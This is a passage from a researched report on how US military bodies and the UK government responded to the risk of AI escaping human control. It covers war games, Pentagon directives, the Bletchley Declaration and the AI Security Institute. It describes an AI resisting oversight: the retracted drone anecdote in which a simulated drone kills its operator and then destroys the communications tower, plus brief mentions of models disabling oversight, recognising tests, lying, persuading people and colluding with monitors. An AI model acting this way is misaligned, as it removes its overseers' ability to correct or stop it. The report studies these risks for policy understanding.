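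Players unsurprisingly asked for better ways to identify the attacker, since RAND had withheld its identity in the first turn. Players of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* also struggled to work out who was behind events, because protest, foreign propaganda and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing.

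Girven, who works on the games at RAND, describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The games show how people reason about a crisis, but we can learn less from them about officials than the setting suggests. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency games, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Law students and academics took part in Societal Warfare. RAND chose the games' subjects itself, and donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn helped pay for Robot Insurgency.

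### Would the first country to build AGI stay ahead?

The outcome of the rivalry depends partly on how quickly AGI would improve. Geist and Lohn described Bostrom's view that an AI able to improve itself might become superhuman within hours or minutes. Rivals would then have no time to catch up, and the country that built the AI would either gain an enormous lead or lose control of the system. Either outcome could be permanent.

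Frelinger and Mueller expected a longer and more uneven transition, in which AI advances faster in some fields than in others. Rivals could then copy the advances, adapt to them or defend against them. Mitre pointed out that in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. CNAS (2026) likewise argued that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost.

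The atomic bomb offers some support for this, since the United States was the only country to have it for four years and did not gain lasting dominance over the Soviet Union. But the comparison is much less reassuring if AGI can do most of the research needed to improve itself, which the bomb could not do. RAND's researchers have not settled the matter, and Mitre and Predd kept a decisive wonder weapon on their list.

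Strategists also disagree with existential risk researchers about who would gain an advantage from AGI. They usually assume that the country that builds it can use it. If nobody can control it, as Carlsmith feared, that country would suffer along with everyone else. Mitre's fourth problem and Root's last model allow for this, but Rideout is mainly a plan for dealing with other countries.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported that the same two questions divided players in the Two Moonshots games. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were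 willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

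## What did armed forces and defence ministries make of the risk?

Armed forces worried mostly about AI that fails in combat, speeds up a crisis, becomes too involved in nuclear launch decisions or gives China an advantage. The Pentagon's main AI policies of 2023 dealt with these dangers rather than human extinction. In December 2025 Congress ordered senior Pentagon officials to plan for AGI, but within weeks the department's leaders argued that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

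### Human judgement over weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. In January 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, approved a new version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive is meant to make failures of such weapons less likely and less harmful.

The central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot. The congressional analyst Kelley Sayler, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that a person can study an area, decide to send a weapon there and then let it operate by itself. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need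 is urgent.

Garamone (2023) wrote in an official Pentagon news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy was the same in the 2023 version as before. The Arms Control Association complained that the Pentagon had again failed to explain what "appropriate" meant. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive allows sales of the weapons to other countries, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of them.

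Both sides were arguing about accidents and the laws of war, not loss of control. The Pentagon's ethical principles of February 2020 require people to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but Carlsmith argues that a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop them.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about that problem at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. By the society's account, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, so it destroyed the communications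 tower the operator used to send orders.

Suppose the drone gets ten points for each site and finds ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them (the numbers are only an illustration).

| What the drone does | Points without a penalty | Points with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and destroys every site | 100 | 50 |
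| Destroys the tower and then every site | 100 | 100 |

The penalty discourages the drone from killing the operator but not from destroying the tower. The trainers could penalise that too, but the drone might find a third way to stop the orders from arriving.

News organisations around the world reported the story, and the Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said it was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

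The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. It also depends on a strange design in which silence from the operator counts as permission. If the drone had needed a "yes" before each attack, destroying the tower would have left it unable to score. Weapons designers can avoid this particular failure with ordinary engineering.

The problem behind Hamilton's example, that an AI system might resist interruption, is more serious than the example itself. The Future of Humanity Institute had asked the White House in 2016 to fund research on preventing it, and researchers have since seen models disable simulated oversight in staged tests. Hamilton's talk is notable mainly because an officer responsible for testing military AI publicly warned other officers about the problem.

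### Chatbots at the Pentagon

In May 2023 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in Baltimore that he was "scared to death" of a different danger, which was how people might use ChatGPT and similar systems. He feared that people would trust fluent answers that nobody had checked, and that enemies would use the technology to spread disinformation.

That August, Hicks set up Task Force Lima under Martell's office to study generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The law firm Akin Gump's *DoD Unveils Generative AI/LLM Task Force* (2023) quotes her instruction to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" its use across the department. GovConWire's *Pentagon’s CDAO Office to Oversee Generative AI Task Force; Craig Martell Quoted* quotes Martell on the risks from badly managed training data and from adversaries who might use the technology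 or disrupt American systems.

In November 2023 Hicks said that the department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, but that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. This restraint was real, but it arose from the systems' unreliability, which is dangerous to an army even if no later model could threaten humanity. A chatbot might invent a supply route, for example.

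In December 2024, the Pentagon replaced the task force with a team whose job was to get generative AI into use faster.

### Flournoy's argument for speed

Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, made the best-known case for moving faster. Flournoy (2023), in *AI Is Already at War*, an article she contributed to Senator Schumer's closed forum on national security, argued in three steps:

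1. Nobody can stop AI progress, because the mathematics is everywhere, many people have the skills, and there is a lot of money to be made.
2. The first military to build AI into its operations on a large scale will decide faster and on better information. If that is China, the United States could lose its military superiority.
3. The Pentagon should therefore speed up its adoption of "responsible" AI, which means better testing and more technical staff as well as faster buying.

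Flournoy noted that the heads of almost every major American AI laboratory had warned of an existential threat. But when she explained why the risks were greatest in national security, she wrote about weapons that pick the wrong target, models whose reasoning nobody can follow, and enemies who corrupt the data. She wanted suppliers to disclose where their training data came from, and she wanted talks with China like the Cold War talks on nuclear arms. She also disclosed that she advised one military AI company and had advised another, so she had a personal interest in faster purchases.

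The usual reply is that a race would make both militaries less careful. Flournoy asked for more testing, but testing takes time, and an official who believes that the first military to master AI will win has a strong reason to cut testing short.

The existential risk her proposal would add depends on what the military buys. Software that predicts when a ship's engine will fail brings AGI no closer, but large contracts for the most capable general-purpose models speed up its development by giving the models' developers more money and a powerful customer that wants the next model soon.

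Her first step is also weaker than the other two. It may be impossible to stop all AI research, but limits on advanced chips could still slow work on the most capable models.

### Keeping people in nuclear decisions

Nuclear launch is the clearest case in which armed forces accepted a limit on AI. In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

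In February 2023 the State Department published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, asking every country that joined to keep human control over nuclear decisions. The department removed that request from the final version in November 2023. In the final declaration, which is not binding, it asks governments to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

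On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since no government is known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement also included no way to verify that either country was keeping to it.

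The promise allows many uses of AI. Flournoy wrote in 2023 that the Pentagon had forbidden AI in nuclear command and control, but the posture review did not go that far. In the same article, she described how US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, uses AI to help warn of the movement of nuclear-armed missiles. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, and Philip Reiner described the arrangement better in their foreword to a survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They wrote that policy keeps AI out of the launch decision itself, while AI is spreading through the sensors, warning systems and advice on which the decision depends.

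If an AI-based warning system reports forty incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond, a person still decides, as the promise requires, but has no time to check whether the warning is correct. The 2022 wording covers this case better than the Lima statement because it also requires a human in the actions that inform the decision.

Support for the rule is very broad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that, in the same survey, 96% of respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems autonomously. People can support the rule without believing in AGI. It makes one kind of catastrophe less likely, but it would not protect against an AI system that escaped control elsewhere.

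The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in June 2022, was mainly a plan for adopting AI. Nine months earlier, the government had promised to work with the military on preventing catastrophic risks from the technology. The strategy's firmest promise about a possible catastrophe was that politicians would keep control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever AI the systems around them used. It also ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase almost as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels".

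### Mark Beall's two races

A few people with Pentagon experience worried about losing control of AI. Mark Beall directed AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and later helped found Gladstone AI, the company that warned the State Department about extinction. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to AI researchers and officials in Washington, Beall (2025) argued that the United States was in two races and that confusing them "invites catastrophe".

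Beall wanted the United States to win the first race, the competition with China for military and economic strength. The second is humanity's race to make AGI safe before somebody builds it. He said that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped, and that there might be only about 1,000 days left to prepare.

His programme had three parts:

- **Protect.** Tighten export controls, secure the AI laboratories against spies, and fund research on making AI do what people intend on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
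- **Promote.** Remove the bureaucracy that keeps AI from soldiers and intelligence officers, and make the Pentagon "twice as lethal at half the cost".
- **Prepare.** Test models in secret for signs that people could lose control of them, watch for foreign AGI programmes, and negotiate an AGI treaty with China. If AGI threatened the constitutional order, the government might have to take over its development.

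Beall and Flournoy both wanted faster military adoption of AI and talks with China, but they differed widely on the danger. Flournoy thought it was manageable with good testing. Beall said that the race with China to AGI could not be won, "only survived", and that nobody yet knew how to build advanced AI that people could reliably steer.

Both races use the same chips, companies and models, so Beall's plan works only if the government can push military uses forward while holding back the most general systems. He gave few details about how it would do that.

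### The Pentagon's AGI committee

Two months after Beall's speech, a Senate bill proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (LegiPlex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604*, 2025). Congress included a version of the committee in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, but renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The act became law on 18 December 2025.

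AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the full text. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-in-command of each armed service. They have to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
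- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AGI, and plan defences
- study how commanders can keep oversight of AI and override it

The last task comes closest to addressing loss of control. But Congress asked for guardrails that keep humans in decisions only "to the extent practical", and it did not specifically ask whether AGI could escape control or cause extinction. Congress also left AGI undefined, as Lawfare pointed out, so the committee can decide when the subject has become urgent.

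The list of members oddly leaves out the Pentagon's policy office, which wrote the directive on autonomous weapons, although the defence secretary can add a seat for it.

The act still marked a notable change from 2017, when the JASON scientists advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest. Eight years later, the law required some of the Pentagon's most senior officers to plan for AGI. ARI, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, counted the committee among its policy wins.

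Its practical effect is much less certain. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027, and it closes at the end of that year. By 30 June 2026, three months after the legal deadline for setting up the committee, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had done so or that the committee had met, though the Pentagon did not have to announce either step. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the Pentagon's plans, with an emphasis on competition with China.

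### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Three weeks after the act became law, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued in a strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant only that soldiers should put up with models that sometimes misunderstand them. But researchers also use "alignment" to mean the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and Hegseth was willing to accept an imperfect solution before the AGI committee had studied the question.

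In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval. The contract requirement gives the government control over suppliers, which is separate from human control over AI.

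Senator Ruben Gallego feared the rewrite would be too hasty. In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire, and warned that enemies might manipulate poorly tested systems into causing incidents that would lead the United States to lose its bases abroad. Congress has considered setting its own rules. A House draft of the next defence act would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and a Senate draft would write much more of the policy into law.

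The Pentagon has also struggled to apply the rules it already has. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a review of ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of them said the requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after it went into service. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. The division that teaches the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought the division was unlikely to grow.

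Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that September that up to two million people a week were using its GenAI.mil platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users in the department before. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that he was responding to proposals from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow AI development, which he called "unilateral disarmament". This objection, like Mitre's to a moratorium, is much weaker against a pause that China also joined, which Senator Bernie Sanders had asked Trump to negotiate.

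The opposite worry had become more concrete that summer, after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that runaway AI was as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation, and that the Pentagon had so far avoided its responsibility to assess such risks. The Hungarian daily Népszava relayed his remarks from Politico in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*.

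In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts called more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Bostrom's word for a machine that might end humanity now covered ordinary government software, so its use in Pentagon documents is now weak evidence of concern about extinction.

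### What military writers and practitioners think

Military journals have gone further than official policy. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press in February, Zweibelson (2026) called AGI an existential contest for human civilisation and argued that existing theories of war could not deal with it.

The article opens with a scenario in which an American AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can defend them against China, and in May 2030 they give it control of all defence systems. The Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds. Within hours the two AGIs have destroyed each other and nearly all modern technology, leaving people alive but in seventeenth-century conditions.

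Zweibelson, a military theorist, divides opinion into "boomers", who think AI will remain a tool, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who think AGI is unstoppable but that people can prepare for it carefully. He wants the United States to reach AGI first and to hinder China with sanctions and trade restrictions. He argues that a lead of a year or two would leave time to make the technology safer. Less powerful but trusted AI systems could monitor stronger ones, although a clever system might get the weaker ones to cooperate with it.

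He also warns that fear of a Chinese victory could push democracies into risks they would otherwise avoid. This warning is hard to reconcile with his call to win the race. A two-year lead improves safety only if the leader uses the time to work on safety, and a government that raced out of fear of China may not dare to slow down.

The article shows how existential risk research reached military readers, since it draws heavily on Bostrom and on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave, on average, about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but Zweibelson misreports this as one in three experts expecting AI to harm or eliminate humanity. He expects many traditional theorists to reject his argument because they believe that technology changes how people fight but not the nature of war.

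Between April and July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security specialists, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that nearly half had served in the Defense Department.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Top threats from advanced AI | Misuse by adversaries (72%), automated disinformation (51%), people gradually ceding decisions to AI (39%) |
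| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | A quarter of respondents said at least 10% |
| Could operators stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits and make it safe again? | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation; 26% said it is difficult or impossible |

Most respondents thought loss of control was quite likely but a global catastrophe was much less likely. They may have pictured AI systems that escape for a while and do limited damage, as in the Hugging Face incident, rather than the permanent loss of human power that Carlsmith described. Still, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable.

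Concern is probably lower in the armed forces as a whole than among these respondents. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey, and more than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who choose that work are likely to take the dangers more seriously than the average officer. But they also write the threat assessments, and on the whole they favoured more caution than Hegseth did in his memo.

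## Why did the UK put the risk at the centre of its AI policy in 2023?

Rishi Sunak's government turned to the most extreme risks from AI in late spring 2023, when scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly warning about them. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had been advising officials on such risks for years, and testing AI models offered Britain a way to lead other countries without passing a law. Officials concluded only that they could not rule out people losing control of AI, not that it was probable.

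### The groundwork in Oxford and Cambridge

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) gave ministers a costed list of measures against extreme risks two years before they held a summit on the subject. Eight other contributors, nearly all from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, helped compile it. It concentrated on biological risks and AI because policymakers paid less attention to these than to climate change or nuclear war. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the next hundred years at one in six.

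| Proposal on AI in *Future Proof* | Yearly cost | What the government had done by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | £600,000 | Set up a taskforce to study the most advanced models |
| Bring AI experts into Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million | Hired researchers for the taskforce |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their working lives | £200,000 | Begun building tests, mainly for companies' models |
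| Free computing power for AI safety research and socially useful projects | £35 million | Announced about £900 million for a supercomputer and a research computing service, for AI research in general |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | None given | Promised that politicians would control nuclear weapons, but allowed AI in the systems around them |

The resemblance doesn't prove that ministers were working from the list. They presented the computing money as an investment in the economy, and they hired most of the experts only after ChatGPT came out. *Future Proof* helps explain why Britain had people and proposals ready, but not why ministers acted when they did.

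The researchers also pressed their case in Parliament and on a podcast. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord suggested to the House of Lords inquiry on extreme risks that the government create one unit to commission research on AI and biological risks and another to improve how it managed extreme risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, asked the same committee to ensure that official risk assessments could handle unprecedented events. A week after *Future Proof* appeared, the investor Matt Clifford interviewed three of the people behind it for a podcast episode of the same name. Two years later, Clifford was helping to organise the summit as Sunak's representative.

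### The white paper of March 2023

The government published its plan for regulating AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a week after the open letter that called for a pause in training. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. Health regulators, for example, would still oversee a hospital's diagnostic software, and financial regulators would still oversee a bank's lending software. The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

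According to *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment, this approach had already produced several new initiatives suited to their fields. It works well for risks that come from one particular use of AI, but less well for a general-purpose model that can draft a bank's letters and help someone break into the bank, because no regulator is responsible for the model itself.

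In March 2023, officials proposed a central team to assess risks that fell between regulators, and one of their examples was "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The government was therefore using the idea before Sunak met AI companies that May, which some histories wrongly give as its first use, and the idea had already appeared in the 2021 strategy. But in March it was one example of an unlikely risk, in a box in a long document about helping businesses to innovate.

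### How £100 million for adoption became £100 million for safety

The money for Britain's AI safety work also came before the meeting, and ministers first announced it mainly to help Britain build and use AI. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, the government said that a Foundation Model Taskforce would invest in infrastructure and in buying AI for public services. Foundation models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted Britain to be "globally competitive" in these models and hoped they would raise productivity. The government also promised to make them safe and reliable, mainly so that people would trust them enough to use them.

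The government's emphasis changed within eight weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later all three heads signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In early June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

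On 18 June, the government announced the taskforce's chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had called in the *Financial Times* for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI. Safety research was now a key focus of the taskforce, and the companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, quoted his appeal for staff: "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". As recently as April, the same £100 million had been meant for infrastructure and procurement.

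The companies probably helped to bring about this change, but they had commercial reasons to describe their technology as powerful. The Government Office for Science noted in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (October 2023) that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that a reputation for powerful models helped companies to attract investors. But Hinton and Bengio, who were not selling models, gave warnings similar to the companies'.

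National ambition probably mattered as much as fear. Sunak used the May meeting to argue that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion on AI safety. The largest companies were American, and the European Union was already writing a comprehensive AI law, so Britain could not expect to set global rules. But DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and the government could host a summit and hire people to test models. Both were also much easier and quicker than passing a new law, which the government had just said it did not want.

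### Who advised the taskforce?

The taskforce copied the structure of the taskforce that had bought Covid-19 vaccines, with an outside chair who reported directly to the prime minister and could make decisions quickly. In September 2023 the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced its first advisers, who are listed in a progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

| Adviser | Position in September 2023 |
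|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher at the Université de Montréal |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and works on cybersecurity |
| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
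| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board and Sunak's joint representative for the summit |

Three of the seven came from the security services or the national security staff, and two had warned publicly about losing control of AI. None specialised in discrimination, employment or privacy. The security officials were a sensible choice for a body focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they gave it access to intelligence that university researchers could not see.

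When Hogarth arrived in June, the department that housed the taskforce employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, and that researcher had three years' experience. By September the taskforce's team had more than 50 years of experience between them, and by Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the total was 150. The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, and two nonprofits that work on AI safety, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

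Several partner organisations also came from that small field. ARC Evals, part of the centre Christiano had co-founded, tested whether models could copy themselves and survive without human help. At RAND the taskforce worked with Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton, who was then studying whether chatbots helped people plan biological attacks. Hogarth also went outside the field, bringing in the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, who were to develop tests of AI's effects on society.

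Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The trade association techUK lists the institute's three priorities as testing advanced models, researching AI safety and sharing information, in *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. Araujo and colleagues credit Britain with inventing this kind of institute, which the United States copied immediately and Japan copied the following February. By 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Like its American counterpart, it could ask companies for access but not demand it.

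### How did officials weigh loss of control against misuse?

In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government said it would focus on two dangers: people misusing AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and people losing control of advanced systems. It published three papers on these dangers in the last week of October. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, Sunak presented the papers as a way to address public fears "head on".

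Officials were much more confident in the case for worrying about misuse, because fraudsters and hackers already existed and could be expected to use better tools. One of the papers, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments and concluded that up to 2025 generative AI was more likely to make existing dangers worse than to create new ones.

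In the *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, officials described two ways people might lose control of AI. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. The officials pointed out that medical algorithms had already misdiagnosed patients, and that organisations kept using such systems because they were often still as good as people, or cheaper. Moon and Boudreaux at RAND later studied this gradual loss of control.

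In the second, AI systems actively work to reduce human control. Officials broke this down into two requirements:

- **Disposition.** The system must tend to act in ways that reduce human control, either because somebody told it to or because it has a goal its makers did not intend.
- **Capability.** It must be able to succeed when people try to stop it.

A terrorist could give a system the disposition by instructing it to preserve itself at all costs, so misuse and loss of control overlap. Officials found only early signs of the capability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and in a later survey they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. Models could also maintain consistent lies in simple games. But no system could yet spread and survive on its own, and officials called catastrophic loss of control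 "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The Government Office for Science went furthest. After consulting more than 50 experts, it found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future systems could pose an existential threat, though many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to gain control over something important, such as weapons or finance, and then overcome people's efforts to stop it, including switching it off. The experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to never.

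"Cannot rule out" is a low standard, since governments cannot rule out a great many unlikely disasters. It is a good reason to pay for research, but justifying expensive restrictions would require some idea of how likely the disaster is. In keeping with this, the government paid for testing and research and left companies free to build what they liked.

The same office wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, a company launches a system it calls AGI. The system passes its safety tests, but the evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or has recognised the tests and is hiding something. Part of this scenario has already happened, as Bengio and colleagues found that models now regularly recognise tests.

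### What the Bletchley Declaration left out

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day they agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

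The Bletchley Declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It gives two possible causes, misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse.

The declaration covers both of the summit's dangers, but in mild language. Sunak and the companies had spoken of "existential threats" in May, and Government Office for Science officials used the word "existential" a week before the summit. The declaration does not mention existential risk, extinction or AGI. It refers instead to "catastrophic" harm, which could describe a large cyberattack, so a government could sign without accepting that AI might end humanity.

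The declaration also leaves out military AI, including autonomous weapons and nuclear command, although several of the signatories have nuclear weapons and are adopting AI in their armed forces. Covering these subjects would probably have made it much harder to get both the United States and China to sign.

The signatories also made no specific promises. They resolved to cooperate, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies. They "encourage" companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and the text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

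Alongside the declaration, the countries reached more practical agreements, including one for an international review of the science, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. On the second day a smaller group of governments met ten AI companies to discuss testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records that participants in another session shared Matheny's worry that nobody can withdraw an openly published model.

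### Did the government neglect present harms?

Shortly before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. They wrote that AI was already harming people, for instance when an algorithm got them fired or refused them a loan because of where they lived. They objected that the summit gave large technology companies a prominent place and largely shut out the workers and communities most affected.

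The Government Office for Science accepted part of this argument, writing that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear present ones "would be inefficient". It reported that current models amplified biases in their training data, including misogyny and white supremacism.

One of ministers' two answers was that the problems overlap, so a country that learns to deal with AI's present failures will be better prepared for more serious ones. This is true of only some problems. A method for finding out why a model made a decision would help both a rejected loan applicant and someone checking the model for a hidden goal, but a test for whether a model can help make a virus would not help the loan applicant.

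The other answer was that regulators were already dealing with present harms. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government argued that its approach had let regulators design measures for the risks in their own sectors. The declaration also lists fairness, privacy and bias among the issues that countries urgently need to address.

This division of labour would have been reasonable if the regulators had been equipped for it. The government gave them £10 million that February to improve their AI skills, a tenth of what the taskforce had received. The white paper had also proposed a legal duty on regulators to take account of its five principles, once Parliament had time, but the Conservatives lost office in July 2024 without introducing one. The critics were right that present harms got less money and less of the prime minister's attention, but those harms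 might not have got more without the summit.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. For the critics of 2023 this was mostly a step backwards, but the institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including immediate harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

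The institute kept working on loss of control under its new name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of how well models act autonomously and compares models with PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology. The institute also publishes the international scientific review that began at Bletchley. More than 30 countries supported the second edition, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026).

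Britain still has no law specifically for frontier AI, although Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

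## How did China, the European Union and the United Nations respond?

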